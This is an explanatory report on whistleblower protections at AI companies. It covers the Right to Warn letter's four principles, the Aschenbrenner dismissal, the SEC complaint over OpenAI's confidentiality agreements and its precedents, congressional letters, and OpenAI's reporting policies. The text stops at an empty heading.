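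SB 53 has since weakened this premise in California by protecting some reports of lawful dangers and making certain safety promises legally binding. Soon after the letter appeared, Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, pointed out the link between regulation and reporting. In Mowshowitz's summary, employees have no right to report unsafe conduct if it is legal, so better safety regulation would also give them the right to report more.

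### The four principles

The signers asked advanced AI companies to make four commitments:

1. **Criticism.** The company will neither make nor enforce an agreement that forbids "disparagement" or criticism of it over risk-related concerns. It will not retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. **An anonymous process.** The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to an appropriate independent organisation with relevant expertise.
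3. **Open criticism.** The company will support a culture of open criticism. It will let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation of that kind, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **Public disclosure.** The company will not retaliate against a current or former employee for making confidential information about risks public "after other processes have failed".

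The signers attached conditions to the fourth commitment. They accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

An employee could take confidential information to the public if adequate channels had failed or the company had none. Any company that adopted all four principles before building the anonymous process would have immediately given up the right to punish public disclosures.

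Saunders explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* what kind of information each commitment covers. The first covers public facts and personal opinions. The second covers confidential information connected with a concern. The third also covers confidential information but excludes trade secrets, which he defined as details of how a system works that would help a competitor copy it. The fourth covers all confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets.

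He gave an example of why it matters to distinguish trade secrets from other confidential information. Suppose that people at an AI company openly tell one another that they don't care whether its systems make fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside the company would reveal nothing about how the technology works, so a rival could not use it. But because it is non-public information about the company, a broad NDA would forbid her to repeat it.

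Saunders also described a hypothetical case in which going public would be justified. Eve, an employee, reports a concern through her company's anonymous process, which promises a response within 30 days. After 30 days with no response, she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. If she had ignored the process and posted an angry thread containing intellectual property, the principle would not have protected her.

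Real cases will rarely be as clear as Eve's. The company might answer on day 29 that it has looked into the matter and sees no problem. The signers did not say whether the process would then have failed, or who would decide. Saunders thought companies should not punish people who say in public that the process has failed. In practice, this leaves the employee to decide first whether it has.

It is odd to ask for voluntary promises from companies that, by the letter's own argument, cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Saunders answered that these were "principles, not laws" and that they showed the direction he wanted both laws and company policies to take. Hilton wrote that AI companies were already making voluntary safety commitments, but the public had no good way to tell whether they kept them. If employees could safely report a broken commitment, he argued, the other commitments would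 be worth more. In testimony at a Senate hearing in September 2024, with the letter attached, Saunders (2024) also asked for legislation, calling for an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Saunders told a reporter that the four principles resulted from OpenAI's exit agreements and, according to Business Insider's *He quit OpenAI, branding it reckless* (2024), from the dismissal of an employee who had spoken up about safety and security. The description fits Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case Business Insider recounted next.

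Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which Jan Leike helped lead and which researched how to control superhuman AI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The Information reported at the time that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though it was not clear what information.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast on the day the letter came out. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quotes it. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or its most important algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and some of the leadership, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent it to a couple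 of board members. He said that the leadership was unhappy about this and that the human resources department gave him an official warning.

Several months later OpenAI fired him over a different document, which contained ideas about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, which he called "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time, and he said he had removed anything sensitive first. By his account, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, although it had already published a similar timeline. He also said the company told him that, without the security memo, he would have been warned instead of fired.

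OpenAI, however, officially attributed Aschenbrenner's departure to his leaking internal information. A spokesperson said that the security concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its security and his departure. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...* (Goldman, 2025) gives both versions.

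Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner took security concerns to the board and shared a document with people outside the company. They disagree about whether the document was sensitive and whether the memo played any part in his dismissal. The most important evidence about the memo's role is a remark he says someone made when he was fired, and the public has only his word for it. Nobody outside the company can say with confidence that his dismissal was retaliation, but colleagues who believed him would have had reason to stop trusting the company's internal channels.

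The second principle would have changed Aschenbrenner's situation in two ways. He went to the board under his own name, and an anonymous process might have hidden his identity. His concern would also have gone to regulators and an independent organisation at the same time, so the leadership could not have contained it by reprimanding one person. Saunders's example of a bad process was a telephone line to a single board member who can recognise the caller and keep embarrassing matters quiet. But anonymity might not have helped Aschenbrenner much, because he had already shown the memo to colleagues, and anyone who had read it would have guessed who sent it to the board.

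According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before his first equity vested, a stake worth close to a million dollars. It offered to let him have the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Kokotajlo's equity, by contrast, had already vested. Offering Aschenbrenner something he did not yet own was a more ordinary kind of bargain, but it still required him to promise not to criticise the company.

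### Joshua Achiam's criticism

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and shared the signers' concern about advanced AI, told them publicly that they were making "a serious error". He thought whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but he objected to the fourth principle, which he said would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will".

He worried partly about security, arguing that confidential information from a frontier lab can be "outright dangerous" in the wrong hands, even if the person who discloses it means well. An employee who shows the public exactly how a model's safeguards fail, for example, also shows criminals how to get around them. The third principle protects trade secrets, which is the usual reply to this worry, but the fourth has no such exception, and Saunders himself reads it as covering everything confidential that relates to a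 concern. The duty to avoid unnecessary disclosure offers some protection, though much less than a ban on disclosing certain information would.

Achiam thought the signers should have asked only for the freedom to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material. That would have been safer, but it would have done little for an employee whose evidence is confidential. She could say she was worried but not why, and critics would then complain, as Platformer did about the signers, that her charges were thin.

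Confidential reports to a competent outsider, which the second principle already includes, avoid most of this problem. Bullock and Arnold favour a similar limit in federal law. They praise a bill that would protect reports of danger made to government officials or inside the company, and accept that it would not cover reports to the media or watchdog groups. Drew writes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that AI companies have used worries about trade secrets to lobby against laws with whistleblower protections.

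Achiam also objected that employees would make these disclosures "based on their own judgement". One person out of hundreds might misread a test, or not know that a colleague had already fixed the problem, and nobody can take back a public disclosure. The signers set no minimum level of danger, so a trivial worry would get the same treatment as a warning of mass casualties, and they did not require the employee to have reasonable grounds. Saunders defined a risk-related concern as any argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future, which would cover many ordinary disagreements at an AI company. Achiam read the letter correctly, and the signers could have met much of his objection by requiring a reasonable belief, as California's section 1102.5 does.

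Saunders and Ziegler defended the fourth principle as a way to push companies to build a reporting process that people would use. They thought OpenAI was unlikely to do so unless it faced some consequence for failing, and the freedom to go public was meant to be that consequence. Saunders wrote that "this option should never be used" if the other processes are fair and responsive.

Mowshowitz accepted that purpose but thought the principle went too far. He preferred to keep the rule against disclosure and rely on people to break it in an extreme case and take the consequences. He thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist someone who raises the alarm, even if they dismiss her. He also doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and Aschenbrenner's case supports him on that, because a company can nearly always point to some other reason for a dismissal.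 But his alternative asks a lot of individuals. Kokotajlo believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth merely to keep the right to criticise, and few people will raise the alarm if every warning costs that much.

Achiam also worried about trust between colleagues. He wrote that employees of AI companies had long been free to talk publicly about the chance of catastrophe, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety staff claimed a right to share it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and they would lose their best chance to fix problems early.

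Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this had not been her experience. Colleagues had included her in launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay or stop a release, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply is a good answer to the idea that nobody wants a critic in those discussions, but it does not quite address Achiam's worry about what people would say outside them afterwards.

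Mowshowitz doubted that staff were as free as Achiam believed, since current OpenAI employees did not seem to speak openly. The four who signed the letter did so anonymously, which suggests they feared some reaction. This is not strong evidence against Achiam, however, because they were asking for the right to share confidential information, which he said the companies would not accept.

### OpenAI's answer

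OpenAI responded without accepting or rejecting the four principles. Its spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". The company also said staff already had ways to raise concerns. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that these included an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Google declined to comment to the New York Times, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Washington Post.

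The hotline only partly answered the demand for an anonymous process. The signers had asked for anonymity that employees could verify, and for concerns to reach regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board. OpenAI's brief statement promised none of this. A committee led by the company's own directors and staff was not an independent recipient either. An employee who thought the leadership was the problem would still have "no one to turn to but the company itself", in Hilton's words.

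## The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, the month after OpenAI dropped its standard nondisparagement clause, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's contracts broke federal law. Their case was narrower than the Right to Warn letter's. They only had to show that the contracts could discourage someone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, not that OpenAI's technology was dangerous or that a contract had stopped anyone from reporting.

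### A confidential complaint and a leaked letter

The complaint is still confidential. The whistleblowers' lawyer said in the *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that he had filed it for "one or more employees or former employees". He asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements and the "underlying issues or misconduct" that staff might have been too intimidated to disclose. The complaint may therefore contain allegations about OpenAI that the public has not seen.

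The public has seen only a seven-page follow-up letter. Kohn's firm sent it to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July to press for an immediate investigation. Whistleblowers gave a copy to Senator Grassley's office, according to ABC News. The Washington Post (2024) obtained the letter from his office and reported it on 13 July.

Almost everything outsiders know about the complaint comes from this letter, which lawyers wrote to persuade the SEC. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required the company's consent before anyone disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. The contracts were exhibits to the complaint, so outsiders cannot check this description against them. The description does not quite fit the exit release that Vox published in May, which let departing staff give information to federal agencies.

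Both accounts may be right. The lawyers complained about OpenAI's "prior NDAs", which they said staff had signed over a long period to obtain jobs, severance payments and other benefits. Some of those contracts could easily have been stricter than the release of spring 2024. Kohn also told the Post that the agreements threatened staff with prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity would have covered such reports if they were confidential, but an employee who read only her contract might not have known that.

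OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that "our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that the company had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. OpenAI had not yet published the whistleblower policy. Even if the policy was generous, an employee who had signed a strict contract would have had to guess whether OpenAI would follow the policy or the contract.

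### Rule 21F-17(a)

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up a programme to reward people who report securities violations to the SEC. To keep companies from undermining it, the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17(a), which took effect in August 2011. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such communication, except for certain agreements that protect information about a client's legal representation.

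The words "no person" in the rule include private companies. OpenAI had no listed shares in 2024, but the rule does not mention listing, and a private company can also deceive its investors. Less than a year earlier, the SEC had applied the rule to Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska, which agreed to pay $225,000 over its separation agreements (SEC, 2023). An SEC regional director warned at the time that "both private and public companies" had to comply.

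The SEC reads "impede" broadly. In its first case about restrictive contract language, against the engineering company KBR, it found no apparent instance of KBR stopping an employee from reporting a violation. According to the SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), a "potential chilling effect" was enough to count as impeding.

The agency went further in a 2022 case involving the company NS8. After an employee sent the SEC a tip, an executive named Hansen restricted the employee's access to the company's computer systems and got into the employee's work computer. The SEC concluded that this, too, violated the rule (Cooley PubCo, 2022). Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented. She thought the restrictions had not impeded the employee's communication with the SEC and were a reasonable way to stop him from disclosing company data to others (A&O Shearman,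 *SEC Commissioner Dissent Highlights Challenges In Responding To Whistleblowers*).

Peirce's objection is reasonable in the NS8 case, because an employee without access to his work systems can still telephone a regulator. It is much weaker against a contract that threatens people before they call. The SEC's reading also weakens OpenAI's main defence of its exit papers, that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, because a company can break a rule against making threats even if it never carries them out.

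### Criticism in a report to the SEC

*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, KKC, lists four violations in OpenAI's agreements. One is that the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. A tip about fraud disparages the company, so without an exception, a ban on disparaging the company to any third party would cover the tip.

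The lawyers cited the SEC's case against Brink's, the security company, which paid $400,000. According to the SEC (2022), thousands of new Brink's employees each year signed a confidentiality agreement that barred them from giving company information to any third party without written approval. Anyone who disclosed financial or business information without first notifying the company faced damages of $75,000 plus legal fees. Brink's added that penalty in 2015, shortly after the KBR case. In 2017 it began including whistleblower protections in its executives' severance agreements, but it kept the old terms for rank-and-file employees for two more years.

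A case against the technology company NeuStar is closer to this allegation than the Brink's case, because it involved a ban on criticism rather than a confidentiality agreement. NeuStar's severance agreements forbade former staff to engage with the SEC "in any communication that disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" the company. According to the SEC's *Company Violated Rule Aimed at Protecting Potential Whistleblowers* (2016), the agreements impeded at least one former employee, and NeuStar paid $180,000. NeuStar's clause named the SEC, while OpenAI's 2024 clause referred only to third parties. The 2024 release also preserved the right to give information to agencies, so this allegation is fairly weak against that document. It would be much stronger against an earlier OpenAI contract without that exception.

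### The company's consent

The lawyers also alleged that staff needed OpenAI's permission to disclose confidential information to federal authorities. If the exhibits support this allegation, it would be the most damaging of the four violations. An employee who must ask her employer before contacting the SEC has to identify herself as a whistleblower to the people she wants to report, which defeats the purpose of the SEC's offer to take anonymous tips.

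The SEC's case against KBR is the obvious precedent. In some internal investigations, including some into possible securities violations, KBR had witnesses sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without approval from its legal department. KBR paid $130,000 and added wording saying that staff could report to the SEC and other federal agencies without its approval. Kohn knew this area of law well, and his firm takes credit for filing the first successful SEC case against restrictive NDAs, in 2015.

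He also concluded from the KBR case that OpenAI could not escape a penalty just by fixing its contracts in May 2024. KBR had drafted its statement before Dodd-Frank existed and agreed to correct it, but the SEC penalised it anyway.

### Secrecy about the contract itself

The lawyers objected to terms that kept an agreement secret when the agreement itself violated securities law. OpenAI's 2024 release included a term that kept the agreement secret. A regulator is unlikely to find an illegal clause if the people who signed the agreement may not show it to anyone.

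Their precedent was the SEC's case against J.P. Morgan Securities, the part of the bank that serves brokerage and advisory clients. The firm regularly asked clients to sign a release when it paid or credited them more than $1,000. SEC (2024) quotes a clause that required clients to keep everything to do with the account secret, including "the existence or terms of this Agreement". Clients could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it first. At least 362 people signed, for amounts from about $1,000 to $165,000. The firm paid $18 million, and the SEC gave it no credit for having reported some of the disputes to another regulator.

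According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), Gurbir Grewal, then the agency's head of enforcement, said J.P. Morgan had put clients in "the untenable position of choosing" between money and reporting to the SEC. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice, since they had to promise silence or give up their equity. But the SEC's main objection was that J.P. Morgan's clients could not contact it on their own initiative. The case does not establish that a company breaks the rule merely by keeping a contract secret. OpenAI could argue that the employees who signed the 2024 release were free to take anything to an agency, including the release.

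### Whistleblower awards

The remaining allegation was that OpenAI made staff waive the awards that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers. Such a waiver leaves an employee free to report a violation but removes much of her reason to take the risk. Based on the totals that Bullock and Arnold gave, the awards have averaged about $5 million, more than twice the estimated value of the equity that Kokotajlo thought he was giving up.

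The SEC has repeatedly penalized companies for this kind of waiver. BlueLinx, a distributor of building products, made outgoing employees give up any whistleblower award or risk losing their severance pay. It added the term nearly two years after the rule took effect and paid a $265,000 penalty, according to the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016). At the asset manager BlackRock, more than 1,000 departing employees agreed to "waive any right to recovery of incentives for reporting of misconduct". The SEC's *BlackRock Charged With Removing Whistleblower Incentives in Separation Agreements* (2017) puts the penalty at $340,000.

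Monolith is the most useful comparison, although the lawyers did not cite it for this point. Under its agreements, former employees could file a charge with any government agency but gave up their right to any money that resulted. OpenAI's 2024 release had similar terms, but it waived only money from OpenAI, and whistleblower awards come from the SEC. OpenAI could argue that its waiver did not cover those awards. The SEC could answer that few people reading the waiver within a seven-day deadline would have noticed the difference.

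### Settlements instead of court rulings

KBR, Brink's, BlueLinx, Monolith and J.P. Morgan all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The cases show how the SEC interprets its rule, but no judge reviewed that interpretation. A company with enough money and a strong wish to avoid a finding against it might have fought instead of settling.

The National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) sets out the argument such a company could make. The Dodd-Frank Act forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers, but the SEC's rule applies to every "person" and uses the word "impede", which is not in the statute. The article calls the SEC's use of that word "impossibly broad". A federal court in New York rejected part of this argument in 2021, in a case against Collector's Coffee, which had objected that the rule reached beyond employers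 and their employees. The judge answered that the statute defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who meets its conditions, whether or not that person works for the company.

OpenAI would gain little from the objection the company raised in that case, because OpenAI employed the people who signed most of the disputed contracts. The argument about "impede" would help it more. But a court might find that the SEC stretched the word too far in NS8 and still accept that a company impedes its staff by making them ask permission to talk to the agency.

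### What the lawyers asked for

They asked the SEC to require four things of OpenAI:

1. Hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contains a nondisclosure clause.
2. Notify all past and current employees of the violations, and of their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously.
3. Pay a fine for "each improper agreement".
4. Cure the "chilling effect" of its past practices.

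These settlements normally include a notice to employees. Brink's and BlueLinx agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact former staff and tell them they could give information to the SEC and accept an award. OpenAI's May 2024 memo dealt with equity and nondisparagement, so a former employee who received it could still have believed she had signed away any SEC award.

A separate fine for each agreement could have been expensive, but the earlier penalties varied widely per person who signed. BlackRock paid less than $340 for each departing employee, while J.P. Morgan paid almost $50,000 for each of the 362 clients. J.P. Morgan's penalty is a poor guide to what OpenAI might have paid, because J.P. Morgan Securities is a broker and investment adviser that the SEC regulates directly. The penalties for ordinary employers ranged from $130,000 to $400,000. OpenAI could easily have afforded any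 of these, so the publicity and the notices to staff would have mattered more than the money.

BlackRock's case also shows that OpenAI could get credit for correcting its contracts early and still be penalized. Davis Polk's *SEC Notes Company's Helpful Voluntary Actions in Whistleblower Case* explains that BlackRock removed its waiver in a routine review before the SEC contacted the company, and that the SEC knew of no case in which BlackRock had enforced the waiver. The SEC gave BlackRock credit for this when it accepted the settlement but still imposed the penalty.

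The lawyers also made two weaker arguments. They asked the SEC to check whether OpenAI had broken a criminal law that prohibits retaliation against people who give law enforcement officers truthful information about federal offences. Violating that law carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. But the four violations the lawyers listed were all contract terms, not acts of retaliation. They also argued that President Biden's executive order on AI required the SEC to act, but that argument lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order.

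### Securities violations and safety warnings

The Post's report opened with the allegation that OpenAI had illegally prohibited staff from warning regulators about "the grave risks its technology may pose to humanity". That allegation is broader than Rule 21F-17(a), which protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. If a safety tester believes that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody has misled investors about it, he has no such violation to report. A contract that stopped him from warning the Department of Homeland Security might be unwise or unenforceable for other reasons, but it would not violate this rule.

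The whistleblowers sensibly answered that they were challenging the contracts, not reporting a dangerous model. A confidentiality agreement broad enough to cover test results also covers results that executives have misrepresented to investors, so it discourages some reports that the rule protects. The SEC can therefore object to the whole clause, even if most of the people bound by it will never see a fraud.

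Enforcement can also help people whose concerns have nothing to do with securities. Companies that settle usually adopt broader language than the rule requires. KBR's new wording mentioned other federal agencies, and J.P. Morgan told its clients they could contact "any governmental or regulatory authority". If OpenAI had to send its staff a similar notice, the tester could at least be sure his contract did not stop him from talking to Homeland Security. He would still have no federal protection if OpenAI fired him for it, and the notice would give him no right to talk to a journalist.

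### Reports that stay inside the company

A US Supreme Court ruling narrows the protection further. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior management that he suspected securities violations. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC anything. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets whistleblowers recover twice their lost pay when an employer retaliates.

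In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), all nine justices agreed that he could not. The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation to the SEC. Somers had reported only inside the company, so the Act's ban on retaliation did not cover him. The Court recognised that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects internal reports, but that law has shorter deadlines and more limited remedies, and it mainly covers publicly traded companies.

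Suppose a finance analyst at OpenAI had discovered in 2024 that executives had lied to investors. If she had told her manager first, as most employers ask, and the company had fired her the next day, Dodd-Frank would have given her no claim. A tip to the SEC the evening before could have protected her. Without one, she would have had to rely on California's section 1102.5, because OpenAI was still private.

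*Digital Realty* does not weaken the complaint about the contracts, because Rule 21F-17(a) also covers people who have not yet contacted the SEC. But it gives a well-advised employee a strong reason to go to the SEC before she raises a securities problem with her employer, or at least on the same day. An anonymous company hotline of the kind OpenAI pointed to in June 2024 would not have given her protection under Dodd-Frank.

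### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress began writing to OpenAI soon after the leak. On 22 July, four Democratic senators and one independent, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman how the company would meet its public safety commitments and how it treated its employees.

Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July. According to NDTV, he wrote that OpenAI would not enforce nondisparagement agreements against current and former employees, except where the agreement was mutual. He repeated a promise to devote 20% of the company's computing resources to safety research over several years and cited the new Safety and Security Committee.

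Grassley wrote to Altman the next day. Grassley's staff had asked OpenAI's staff for the company's employment agreements on 19 and 29 July and had not received them. He asked Altman to answer three questions by 15 August. The first was whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and whether he could see the new versions. The second was how many employees had asked since the start of 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed it. The third was how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in that time, and how they had ended.

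The question about requests bore directly on the allegation about consent. A high number would have proved that staff thought they needed permission. But employees who feared their employer's reaction would not have asked, so a low number would have proved very little. Grassley was the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, which Democrats then controlled, so he could not easily force OpenAI to answer.

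He also cited the Post's report that OpenAI had squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into a single week. Some employees thought the company had "failed" its own testing protocol. OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It told the five senators that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the model's risks. This does not settle the dispute, because OpenAI could have consulted them and still left too little time to act on their findings.

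The SEC complaint could do little for the employees who were most worried, because Rule 21F-17(a) did not protect a report about the GPT-4o tests unless OpenAI had told investors something false about the tests.

Altman responded to Grassley's letter on X the same day, writing that "we want current and former employees to be able to raise concerns". He said that OpenAI had in May voided its nondisparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, and repeated that it had never used that right. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, slightly overstated the change in a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald, saying, "We voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May." Kwon had told the senators a day earlier that there was an exception for mutual agreements.

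Bourgeois also said that OpenAI's policy protected the right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local government agency, and that the company had since updated its documents. This came closest to answering the complaint. Altman's and Kwon's public replies mostly covered criticism and equity, which had dominated the news in May, and didn't address the whistleblowers' other concerns about prior consent and SEC awards.

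On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats from Massachusetts, asked about OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers and against conflicts of interest. They wanted to judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). Their examples included a test of an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it.

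Democrats and Republicans therefore agreed that OpenAI owed Congress an explanation. Grassley later introduced a bill, but members of Congress mostly responded with letters. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats were still asking Altman in October 2026 to promise not to fire whistleblowers.

### No public action by the SEC

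By December 2026 the SEC had announced no charges, settlement or other action against OpenAI over its confidentiality agreements. Kohn told the Post in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, which could have meant anything from an acknowledgement to a request for more documents. The Post could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and the SEC did not comment.

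The SEC usually investigates in private, so its silence has several possible explanations. It may never have opened a case, it may have closed one because OpenAI had already changed its contracts, or it may still be investigating. As of December 2026, about two and a half years have passed since OpenAI began to withdraw its terms in May 2024. That is a long wait, but the SEC took longer with Brink's, announcing a settlement more than three years after the company stopped using its restrictive agreement in April 2019.

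Other investigations of OpenAI have become public. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were examining its record on user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The company had just filed confidentially to go public. If it completes the listing, Sarbanes-Oxley will protect employees who report securities fraud internally, including those who have no claim under Dodd-Frank because of *Digital Realty*.

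## What OpenAI's reporting policies promise

OpenAI answered the SEC complaint in July 2024 by pointing to a whistleblower policy that nobody outside the company could read. Outsiders first saw OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) that October. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is 13 pages long. It is fairly generous to people who warn the company or a government, but it offers very little to anyone who warns the public.

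OpenAI dates the Integrity Line, the anonymous channel in both versions, to April 2024. That is about a month before Vox's first article and two months before the Right to Warn letter, so neither can have prompted it. The signers may not have known about the line, or may have thought it fell short of what they wanted. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project founded in Berlin in 2024, interviewed current and former staff of the leading AI companies. A large share of those interviewed did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for the companies to publish their policies. AIWI gave no figures, so it is hard to say how common this was at OpenAI.

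### Who may report, and about what

Both versions cover contractors as well as employees, whereas California's section 1102.5 covers only employees. In 2026 OpenAI added interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI therefore promises not to punish a contractor who attacks its models to find weaknesses and reports one. But a footnote tells contractors to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. That employer may depend on OpenAI for business and be reluctant to pass on bad news.

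The definition leaves out former employees, except in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires the company to cover them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI which of six groups its policy protected from retaliation. OpenAI selected every group except former employees, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Of the eleven current and former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter, seven had already left. A company can still retaliate against former employees by suing them or making it harder for them to sell their shares.

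OpenAI's policies have improved most in what they count as a safety concern. In 2024, the heading "AI safety" covered violations of laws, regulations or company policies on developing, testing and using AI safely. This had the same weakness as American whistleblower law, because a concern qualified only if it involved a broken rule. OpenAI treated complaints about its strategy, research plans and product launches as disagreements over "business or policy decisions".

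OpenAI now defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society", even if nobody has broken a rule. Its examples include failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, gaps in red-teaming or launch processes, weak safeguards against known misuse, and new risks from a model's growing capabilities. An employee's complaint that the company rushed its tests of GPT-4o would fit this definition, though under the old policy it would probably have counted as a complaint about a launch decision.

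Some safety problems also count as misconduct, which OpenAI handles more formally. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include breaking AI safety laws and *intentionally* breaking its AI safety policies. An employee who sees a team skip a required test may not know whether the team did so on purpose. She would do well to report it as both a safety concern and possible misconduct, because OpenAI makes firmer commitments about misconduct.

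### How OpenAI reviews a safety concern

In 2024 OpenAI promised a "fair, accurate, and timely" investigation of alleged misconduct. It referred concerns about business decisions to the teams responsible for the subject. A complaint that a launch was reckless could therefore go to the people who had planned the launch.

OpenAI still encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings first. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team directly or through the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. Compliance consults people who know the subject and decides what to do next. It can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Safety Advisory Group is an internal body, and the Future of Life Institute says the company's leadership can override the group's advice.

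Compliance can also close the matter if it finds that the appropriate people were involved in the decision. OpenAI says the aim is to check whether "the right decision makers" acted on "sufficient information", and that this is not a formal investigation. Suppose a tester reports that a model can plan cyberattacks and that the company is about to release it anyway. If Compliance finds that the executives read her results, discussed them and chose to go ahead, it can end the review without anyone having decided whether the model is safe enough.

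This process is a reasonable way to prevent the bad decisions executives sometimes make because nobody told them about a problem. Compliance officers are also poorly placed to overrule engineers on a technical question. But the process will not satisfy an employee who thinks the leadership knows about the danger and has decided to accept it, which is what worried the letter's signers.

OpenAI also sets weaker deadlines for safety concerns than for misconduct. The 2024 policy had no deadlines and did not promise feedback to people who reported anonymously. OpenAI now aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. After certain cases, including retaliation and harassment, it may contact the person who reported 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to check whether anyone has punished them. For safety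 concerns, it promises only that Compliance will tell the person when the review is over.

OpenAI may apply the same deadlines to both kinds of report in practice. It told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives updates within 30, without distinguishing between the two kinds, and the institute gave it full marks for both deadlines. In Saunders's example, Eve went to a reporter after her company missed a 30-day deadline. But if she had raised a safety concern at OpenAI, she would have had no written deadline by which to judge that the process had failed.

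### Anonymity without the old ban

In 2024 OpenAI prohibited its personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 policy omits that ban. In it, OpenAI writes that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity" and that it will respect a request for anonymity. OpenAI can send questions through the line without learning who answers them, and the person who made the report can decline to meet an investigator.

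The technical promise is useful, but it does not replace the old policy's ban on trying to identify who made a report. A manager who reads a report about an obscure test may remember that only three people worked on it, and he can question them without any metadata. Under the new policy, he breaks a clear rule only if he then punishes the person who made the report, and that person may struggle to prove that he had identified them. OpenAI may have dropped the ban by accident while redrafting, in which case it could easily restore the sentence.

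The policy also protects the identity of people who give their names, but more strongly in the EU. There, OpenAI promises not to reveal a person's identity beyond authorised staff without that person's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Elsewhere, it promises to share information only with a limited number of people who need to know.

### Going to the authorities

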